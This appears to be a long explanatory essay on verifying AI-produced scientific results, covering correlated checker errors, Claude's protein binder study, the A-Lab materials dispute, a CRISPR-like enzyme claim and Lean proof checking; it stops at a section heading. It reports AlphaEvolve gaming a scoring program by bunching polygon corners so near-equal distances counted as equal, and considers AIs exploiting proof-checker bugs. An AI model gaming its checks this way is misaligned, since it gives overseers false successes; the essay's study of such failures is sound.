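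The most different model available can be a worse check if it is less accurate. A check that wrongly passes 20% of useless molecules, with an error correlation of 0.07, would let through about 159 false findings, compared with 137 for a check with an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.42. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found a similar limit in practice. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors, but it changed how often both accepted the same false claim by less than one percentage point, and in one of two comparisons they did so more often.

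### When a second source confirms less

The intuition behind independent checks is that evidence from different sources supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one source, other things being equal. Philosophers of science call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and in 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that it can be false.

Here is a simplified version of their argument. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the correct result. If it is unreliable, it gives a "yes" 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If we start out thinking the hypothesis is 50% likely, two yeses from the same instrument raise that to 79%, while one yes from each of two such instruments raises it to only 71%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two yeses, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument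 is reliable.

Claveau (2013) replied that unreliable sources may be biased instead of random. A biased instrument gives the same answer every time, so getting that answer again adds no information.

| If an unreliable instrument is | Two yeses from one instrument | One yes from each of two |
|---|---|---|
| random | 79% | 71% |
| biased | 61% | 71% |

Language models seem closer to the biased case. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a new session that didn't reveal whose answer it was. Agreement from the same model is therefore weak confirmation, and Claveau's version supports looking for a different source.

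Claveau's reply only partly rescues the thesis, because once he allowed for degrees of independence, he found that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation, though others dispute how he measured those degrees. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2017) reports further failures, including some where the sources are probably reliable. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes argue that the value of agreeing results depends on how one models unreliability. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), they point out that both earlier models assume an unreliable instrument's reports carry no information at all. Most laboratory tests are neither perfect nor uninformative. Before adding a second source, it helps to know whether the first one errs at random, in which case repeating the test may be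 enough, or has a consistent bias.

### How a search wears out a test

A check with independent errors can still fail if the search uses it often enough. If a search submits 1,000 wrong candidates to a test with a 2% false positive rate, about 20 will pass. With only 35 wrong candidates, there is an even chance that at least one passes. This is especially dangerous when a team needs just one success, such as a promising drug, and stops at the first candidate that passes.

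Adding candidates reduces precision if they are worse than the first ones, but a larger number doesn't reduce it by itself. A library ten times as large, with the same proportion of working molecules, would produce ten times as many true findings and ten times as many false ones, so precision would stay the same.

Repeated testing also causes different problems depending on whether the assay's errors are random or consistent. If a useless molecule has a 2% chance of passing each test by accident, resubmitting it will eventually get it through, after 50 attempts on average. If the assay always passes molecules that glow and never passes other useless ones, resubmitting a useless molecule won't change its result, but a search that learns from the results can get many more wrong candidates through. If the first 1,000 candidates produce 20 apparent successes, all of which glow, the search will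 propose more molecules like them. If 500 of the next 1,000 glow and none of them work, 500 wrong candidates pass instead of 20. The assay would still pass only 2% of randomly chosen useless molecules, but the search is no longer choosing randomly. AI systems have found loopholes of this kind in programs that score mathematical constructions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose by learning from a flawed check. They trained models by rewarding answers that matched a key generated by a language model. On a task with a complete set of known answers, accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower than with a correct key, a small loss because the flawed key was nearly right. On a synonym task, the loss was 18.5 points, although that figure is less certain because the reference dictionary omits some real synonyms. The keys mostly erred by leaving out right answers, so the experiment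 is better evidence about false rejections than about loopholes.

### Remedies and their costs

A laboratory can measure how often a check passes the AI's false flags by running it on flags already known to be false. Out of 40, an independent assay would pass about one, while the assay fooled by glowing molecules would pass about 12. Someone must first establish, by a more reliable method, that the 40 are false.

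For two language models there is an easier test, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* calls the consistency floor. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which the tester can see without knowing the right answer. But the test misses a shared error when both models accept only the false claim, because they then look like two models that agree on the truth. Depending on the case, the test revealed between 30 and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared.

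Checks can also reject correct results, and one way to find checks that do is to try them on something known to be correct. Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a correct program. This reduced wrongful rejections of other correct programs from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. Replacing the wrong expected results with the output of a correct program made 3 to 11 times as many sets usable. Both methods require a correct program, which people searching for one often don't have.

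A second method of checking is more expensive but very effective if its errors are independent of the first method's. Suppose the laboratory follows the light-based assay with one that counts surviving bacteria and also passes 95% of true findings and 2% of false ones. About 3 of the 149 false findings remain, and precision rises from 34% to 96%. The second assay also loses about 4 of the 76 true findings, and each further method would lose a few more.

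A held-back test is one whose results the search never receives. It can be a second run of the same assay, which would reduce 20 lucky passes to fewer than one. The 500 glowing molecules would all pass again, so for those the held-back test has to work differently or use different data. Each time the team looks at the result and adjusts the search, some information about the test gets into the search, so the team eventually needs a new test. While material is set aside for the held-back test, the team can't use it to improve the search.

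Limiting the number of attempts makes a search less likely to exploit a test's weaknesses or succeed by luck. But it doesn't improve precision if the candidates are a random selection of the AI's flags. If the laboratory sent only 100 of its 575 flagged molecules, chosen at random, to the independent assay, it would end up with about 13 true findings and 2 false ones. Precision would still be 88%, but the laboratory would miss 87 of the 100 molecules that work.

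## How well has this worked in laboratory science?

The best documented case in laboratory science comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had the company's language model, Claude, design small proteins and paid two outside laboratories to make and test them. Each protein had to be a binder, which is a protein that sticks to a particular target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body and blocking it.

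### 1,320 designs and two laboratories

Shanehsazzadeh chose 16 targets and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run such a project. Two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, then worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with no help on design decisions. They chose where on each target a binder should attach, ran open-source programs that generate protein structures and sequences, and scored the results with programs that predict how two proteins fit together. For each target, a session produced 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising. The laboratories received all of them unchanged. For one target, they also received 30 extra designs that Shanehsazzadeh picked from Claude's pool by a fixed rule.

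The two laboratories were Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California. They received the sequences in shuffled order, without being told which model had designed each protein, in which session, or how highly Claude had ranked it. Neither laboratory saw the other's data. Adaptyv made the proteins without living cells, fixed each one to a sensor and let the target flow over it. Twist made them in human cells, with each protein joined to part of an antibody. A protein that one laboratory failed to produce could therefore still get a fair test at the other. But both relied mainly on surface plasmon resonance, an optical effect in which a signal changes as molecules gather on a surface, so the two tests could in principle share some errors.

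One target, a form of the protein GDF-8, clumped, and neither laboratory could get a usable measurement. Shanehsazzadeh left out the 120 designs for this target, which seems right, because a clumped target can't be used to test whether a design binds. Counting them as failures would lower the overall hit rate by about two percentage points. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 remaining targets had at least one binder.

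The average covers targets with very different success rates. On a target called TREM2, 72 of 90 designs bound, while none of 90 bound to maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. A known binder of that protein worked on Adaptyv's plates, so the assay could detect binding and the designs probably did fail.

Claude's scores did little to predict which targets would fail. The three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while two targets with many binders had 0.72. The scores were more useful within a single target, where they could often identify the better designs. Across the main sessions, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. But laboratory tests were needed to discover that all 90 designs for a target failed.

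Hiding the ranks makes the comparison between top-ranked designs and the rest trustworthy, because laboratory staff could not favour the designs Claude preferred. It does less to support the overall figure of 27%, because a laboratory that too readily counted weak signals as successes would do so for every design. Other precautions address that problem. For example, Twist used an unrelated protein on five of its plates to catch designs that stick to anything.

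### Claude and the competition entries

Adaptyv had already held open design contests for six of the targets and measured the entries in the same laboratory with the same assay. The entrants ranged from experts to beginners, and some TREM2 entries came from AI agents. The table includes only contest entries similar in kind to Claude's designs.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
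|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv wrote in its own account of the project that Claude "surpasses all their hit rates" and cited a more than threefold improvement on 15-PGDH, a comparison based on only one binder on each side. Shanehsazzadeh tested the differences statistically and found a clear advantage on the first four targets and none on the last two.

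There is a reservation about each of the four wins. The reading list in Claude's instructions included results from the TREM2, RBX1 and Nipah G contests, so Claude could learn from what had worked, while the entrants could not. Claude did not simply copy, since 98% of its tested designs had no close match among known protein structures, but knowing where earlier binders attached could still have helped. The latent GDF-8 plate ran without controls. Shanehsazzadeh did not have human experts run a matching project and doesn't claim that Claude did better than an expert would with the same tools and budget.

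Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares Claude's hit rates of 22 to 35%, depending on the set-up, with a typical 10 to 15% taken from a public database. Hit rates in the study ranged from 0 to 80% between targets, so a comparison across different sets of targets is only rough.

### Who read the curves?

The sensor's curve rises as molecules gather and falls as they leave. A person or a program must then decide whether the curve shows binding. Real binding usually gives a curve that bends and levels off. A change in the liquid can produce a square step instead, which a curve-fitting program may mistake for binding.

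Adaptyv made its own judgement of whether each design was a binder. Twist supplied fitted numbers and used a different criterion for a binder, so Shanehsazzadeh had all of Twist's raw curves labelled from scratch and Adaptyv's curves graded by the same standard. In a statement on the use of AI, Shanehsazzadeh attributes this labelling to Claude models working under the author's direction. The author checked the analyses against the released data.

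In the methods, Shanehsazzadeh also mentions two "independent visual reads" of every design that showed any response. The two readers agreed on 98% of Twist's designs and 96% of Adaptyv's, but Shanehsazzadeh doesn't name them. If both were Claude models, as the statement suggests, their agreement is weak evidence, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The readers worked on each laboratory's data without seeing the other laboratory's, but Shanehsazzadeh doesn't say whether they could see Claude's ranks.

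The system that proposed the proteins also helped judge them. Some of its corrections look sensible. Adaptyv reported one design as a weak binder, but the curve was a square step and Twist saw no binding, so the final count excludes it. Another design passed on Twist's numbers, but its curves were also square steps, and the same steps appeared when Twist tried the unrelated protein.

Claude's labelling and the rule for combining the two laboratories' results raised the hit rate by only 1.4 percentage points over the rate from Adaptyv's own verdicts, which don't depend on Claude's grading. Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders, or 25% of the designs. The combined count removed one of these and added 19 that Adaptyv had rejected (12), failed to produce (5) or not tested (2).

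That rule also has a weakness, because Shanehsazzadeh wrote it after both laboratories had reported. Anyone who chooses a rule at that stage can favour the version that gives the better result, even unintentionally. Writing it beforehand would have taken almost no effort. The main result is nearly the same without the rule, but it is less certain which individual designs should count as binders. For example, fourteen designs needed a case-by-case decision, and six of them were counted as binders.

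The two laboratories' original results agreed on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 89%. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, since about three quarters of the designs failed at each laboratory. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

These figures imply that roughly 250 designs, about 20%, were positive at both laboratories. Requiring two positives would be too strict for some targets. For example, Twist tested RBX1 with a second protein attached that covers part of RBX1's surface, so a design could test negative at Twist and still bind RBX1 alone.

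Anthropic's post describes another case of Claude reading raw measurements, from a chemical sample. Four peaks in the data probably came from hydrogen atoms that heavy water would replace, which would make the peaks shrink or vanish. Claude first reported that all four had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its corrected reading matched the laboratory operator's. This was a single routine sample, but Claude made the error in the step that turns a measurement into a finding.

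### The A-Lab's new materials

An earlier project had no separate check like Adaptyv's. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the products. It was given 58 compounds to make, all of which calculations had predicted to be stable. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab made 41 of them in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

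The check was X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so chemists can use the pattern to identify it. The X-ray measurement did not depend on the prediction, but software interpreted the results. Machine-learning models proposed which compounds were in the powder, and an automated program adjusted a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one. Because the compounds were supposed to be new, no measured patterns of them existed for comparison, so the software used patterns calculated from the predicted structures.

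Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that the project had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated analysis unreliable and also found an error in the predictions, which assigned each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, so a material predicted to be new may be one that chemists already know.

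The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have very similar X-ray patterns. If the software checks only for the ordered one, it can mistake a known disordered material for the new compound. The prediction and the interpretation then rest on the same mistaken assumption, that the atoms are in order. A better X-ray machine would not remove that assumption, but a chemist who asked what else could produce the pattern might notice it.

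Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is partly a fair defence, because the robots did mix, heat and measure the samples without help. But it doesn't support the claim of 41 new materials, which depended on a correct interpretation of the patterns.

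### An enzyme system with no known function

Shanehsazzadeh measured whether Claude's proteins bound, but nobody determined the structure of any design or tested whether it changed what its target does. A protein could bind somewhere other than where Claude intended and still count as a success. The 354 successes also represent fewer than 354 separate ideas, because Claude often submitted several variants of one basic shape. All 12 binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, came from four shapes.

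A month later, a public dispute arose over the difference between a confirmed observation and a discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have adapted it into a tool for editing genes.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The work ran for 21.5 hours across 949 agent sessions without human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

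One agent found the announced system during a side investigation. It was reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, when it found a repeating pattern. Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether the pattern matched any known system and searched for earlier publications on it. The system consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short DNA sequence.

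Anthropic's scientists then tested part of this in the laboratory and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In existing data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are probably more than an accident of the sequence. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knew what the system does.

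Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports a widely shared post by one biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. For this biologist, the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

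Anthropic's announcement points out that CRISPR, too, first attracted attention as an unusual repeat. The comparison supports the biologists as much as the company, because researchers described the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but experiments did not show that they help bacteria resist viruses until twenty years later. Many odd patterns never turn out to matter, and only testing this one's function can show whether it does. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, nevertheless calls the work a major advancement because the AI made the find mostly on its own. That judgement concerns the search, so it can be right even if the enzyme proves unimportant.

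The claim that the AI worked independently is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already discovered the pattern. He also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied that it had, and Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

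Experiments on the virus cannot settle who noticed the repeats first or whether Claude had seen Mestre's work, because the short RNAs would be there either way. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre's earlier description was in unpublished doctoral work, which would explain why a literature search did not reveal it. To check the denial that Claude had seen the work, an outsider would need Anthropic's records of what the model learned from and what its agents read. Checking the priority claim would require dated drafts from Copenhagen.

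The priority dispute does not weaken the evidence for the observation. Agreement between the two groups makes it slightly more credible, but only if they found the pattern independently.

### From a dish to a patient

A binding assay doesn't measure the effects that matter most in a drug. Adaptyv says Claude's proteins would still have to be made into stable forms that a factory can produce reliably, have the intended effect in living cells, be tested in more realistic tissue models, and finally be shown to be safe and beneficial. A molecule can fail at any of these stages after passing the earlier ones.

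Some AI proposals have passed an initial laboratory test. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested drugs against three types of protein that affect which genes a cell uses. A Stanford laboratory tested them on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, and drugs against two of the three types reduced scarring. Some of the co-authors worked at Google, so the test was not fully independent of the system's makers. Three suggestions are also too few to show much about how often the system's suggestions work.

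Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design a drug, rentosertib, to attack it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs received either the drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial could still find no benefit.

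Another company, Recursion, had less success with REC-994, a drug for a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Its founders had found the compound by using software to compare images of treated cells, and it then reduced the abnormalities in mice. In a year-long trial the drug appeared safe, and brain scans suggested a possible benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

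The cell images and the mouse experiments may both have been accurate. An assay can confirm that a substance had a certain effect under certain conditions, but this doesn't establish that the effect carries over to patients. For REC-994, it took a trial lasting more than a year to find out that the effect probably didn't carry over.

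## How far can a mechanical proof check be trusted?

A theorem is true if every step of its proof is valid, so checking the steps is enough to confirm it. In drug research, by contrast, even an accurate assay can't settle whether a drug will help a patient. Checking a step of a proof can take moments, even though finding the whole proof may take decades.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

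2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays searching for the factors. Anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication, without knowing how he found them.

Computer scientists call such factors a certificate, meaning extra output that makes an answer easy to confirm. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. Suppose a host asks a program whether a group of guests can sit at two tables with no enemies at the same table. The certificate for a yes is a seating plan, and the certificate for a no is a ring of an odd number of guests, such as five, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which an odd number of people can't do. The host can check either answer even if the program has bugs.

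Some AI results come with certificates that are almost as simple. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that three people working with Claude found one with 668 rows in August 2026, which had been the smallest size with no known example. A computer can confirm it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

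A claim about infinitely many cases usually has no such short certificate, so a proof checker treats the whole proof as the certificate.

### What the kernel does

To use the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI first writes a formal statement of the theorem in Lean's language, where every word has an exact definition. They then write a proof, which Lean turns into a proof term, a complete record of what justifies each step. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it.

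Suppose one theorem is that every number divisible by 4 is even, and another is that 116 is divisible by 4. The proof term for "116 is even" applies the first theorem to the second. The kernel confirms that the second theorem proves exactly the condition the first requires for 116, and would reject a theorem about 118 in its place. Very long proofs consist of steps about this small.

The kernel accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, whether they come from an unreliable AI or a famous mathematician. Mistakes in the software that helped to find a proof don't undermine the check, because the kernel checks that software's output. People therefore have to understand and trust only the kernel. This meets the condition that Duede and Davey set for gaining knowledge from a proof nobody can read.

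### The proofs of 2026

AI systems produced several major proofs in 2026 and wrote them in Lean. The lengths below come from Liu and, for VP ≠ VNP, from 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Theorem | Released by | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI, September | 230,000 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | 600,000 |
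| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, November | 73,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI, November | 440,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, November | 17 million |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but Liu considers the version without one harder and more interesting. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version, though Liu notes that they had not yet published its numerical part. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a self-contained proof of OpenAI's theorem with a simpler construction, so people can also check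 the theorem by reading a different argument.

VP ≠ VNP is about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs less than four hours apart, and 新智元 reports that they used different methods. Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician outside the company had time to read it.

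The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, received the most thorough check. Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November. A day later, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in it. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, which several independently written checkers had accepted. Two comparison tools had also confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, in a definition that experts had examined beforehand.

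### Is it the theorem people mean?

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, whether or not that statement means what was intended. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

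A mistake that makes a formal statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and the failure would reveal the problem. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately introduces one into Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A condition such as p + q − n = 0 looks equivalent to p + q = n. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so p = q = 3 satisfies the condition for every n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the right sum only for 6.

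A less artificial mismatch occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and showing that it is mathematically well defined is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They say the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer settles whether the proof is valid.

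The amount people must read to answer that question varies enormously. The Riemann hypothesis uses concepts that Mathlib already defines. But the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that affect what the statement means. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are correct. This is reasonable evidence, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and block the proof, as in the Fermat example. But it doesn't protect against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

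Sometimes a paper's Lean code does not include the main result. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code contained the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did.

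### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

Lean also lets users declare axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Anyone can declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The keyword "sorry" similarly fills a gap in a proof with an assumption. Anyone who checks can easily detect these assumptions, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms used in ordinary Lean mathematics.

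Errors in the kernel itself are harder to detect. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof. The kernel had failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore anything at all (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

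The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he says he knows of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. The Collatz case supports this view less than it seems to. Nanoda examined the part that Lean skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but Kumar used a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

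A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its programmers had copied that part of its design from the official kernel. As with the AI judges and the students' programs, checkers can't catch each other's errors when they fail on the same inputs, and copying makes that likely.

Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still let an error through, so the developers added a version in another programming language. Several of these kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an error in that proof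 would have had to get past all of them.

Nobody seems to have caught an AI exploiting bugs in Lean on its own initiative. Breitner, who supervised con-leche, had seen no AI agent try it unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### The written proof and the credit

A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so Lean's acceptance of that proof was no evidence for the argument they had submitted.

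Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof of blowup with a force. A lemma in the paper controls a certain number of derivatives of one quantity by using four more derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean code uses five more. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim the paper is wrong. The difference matters mainly to mathematicians who want to reuse the lemma, because Lean has confirmed only the weaker version.

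Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from deciding whether a particular theorem has been translated faithfully, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

A Lean check doesn't show whether a result is new, either. In January 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof of one, number 397, was valid, but the problem had already been solved by 2012. Liu notes that it appeared that year in a test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

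The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. As with the viral DNA repeats, checking the result cannot settle such a dispute, but an expert can sometimes recognise earlier work in a proof. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses OpenAI's solution to a problem in quantum information that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen could see that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper ended. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but still needed time to understand it.

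### Scoring programs and answer keys

Much AI work in mathematics relies on weaker automatic checks than Lean. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects, then keeps and improves the programs that a scoring program rates highly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

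AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring. Terence Tao described on his blog how the team asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the program counted unequal distances as equal and gave a high score to a polygon that did not solve the problem.

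One remedy is to calculate with exact numbers. Another is to give credit only for what the program can prove. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments may miss it passing through a wall in between, so the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa.

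A scoring program is usually more vulnerable than Lean's kernel because someone writes it for a single problem, often within hours, and few other people test it.

An answer key can also be wrong where the AI is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with definite answers. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors.

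As the AI improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the answer key are the key's fault. If an AI is wrong on 2% of problems and the key on 6%, and they rarely err on the same ones, the key is at fault in about three quarters of their disagreements. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an even higher share for 230 physics questions from a well-known test, Humanity's Last Exam. The grading had rejected a model's answers to 98 of these questions. Of those 98, 86 had errors in the question or the official answer, 4 had grading errors, and the model was at fault in only 8. Because the re-examination started from rejected answers, it could not find questions where the model and the key had made the same mistake.

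## How are software flaws reported by AI confirmed?

Developers can check a software flaw reported by an AI without knowing the answer in advance, because they can run the program and see what it does. The AI reads the source code and reports places where something could go wrong, and the developers try to make it go wrong. This works well for ordinary bugs. It is less conclusive for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what they should not be able to do, because people first have to decide what users should be able to do.

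### From an argument to a vulnerability

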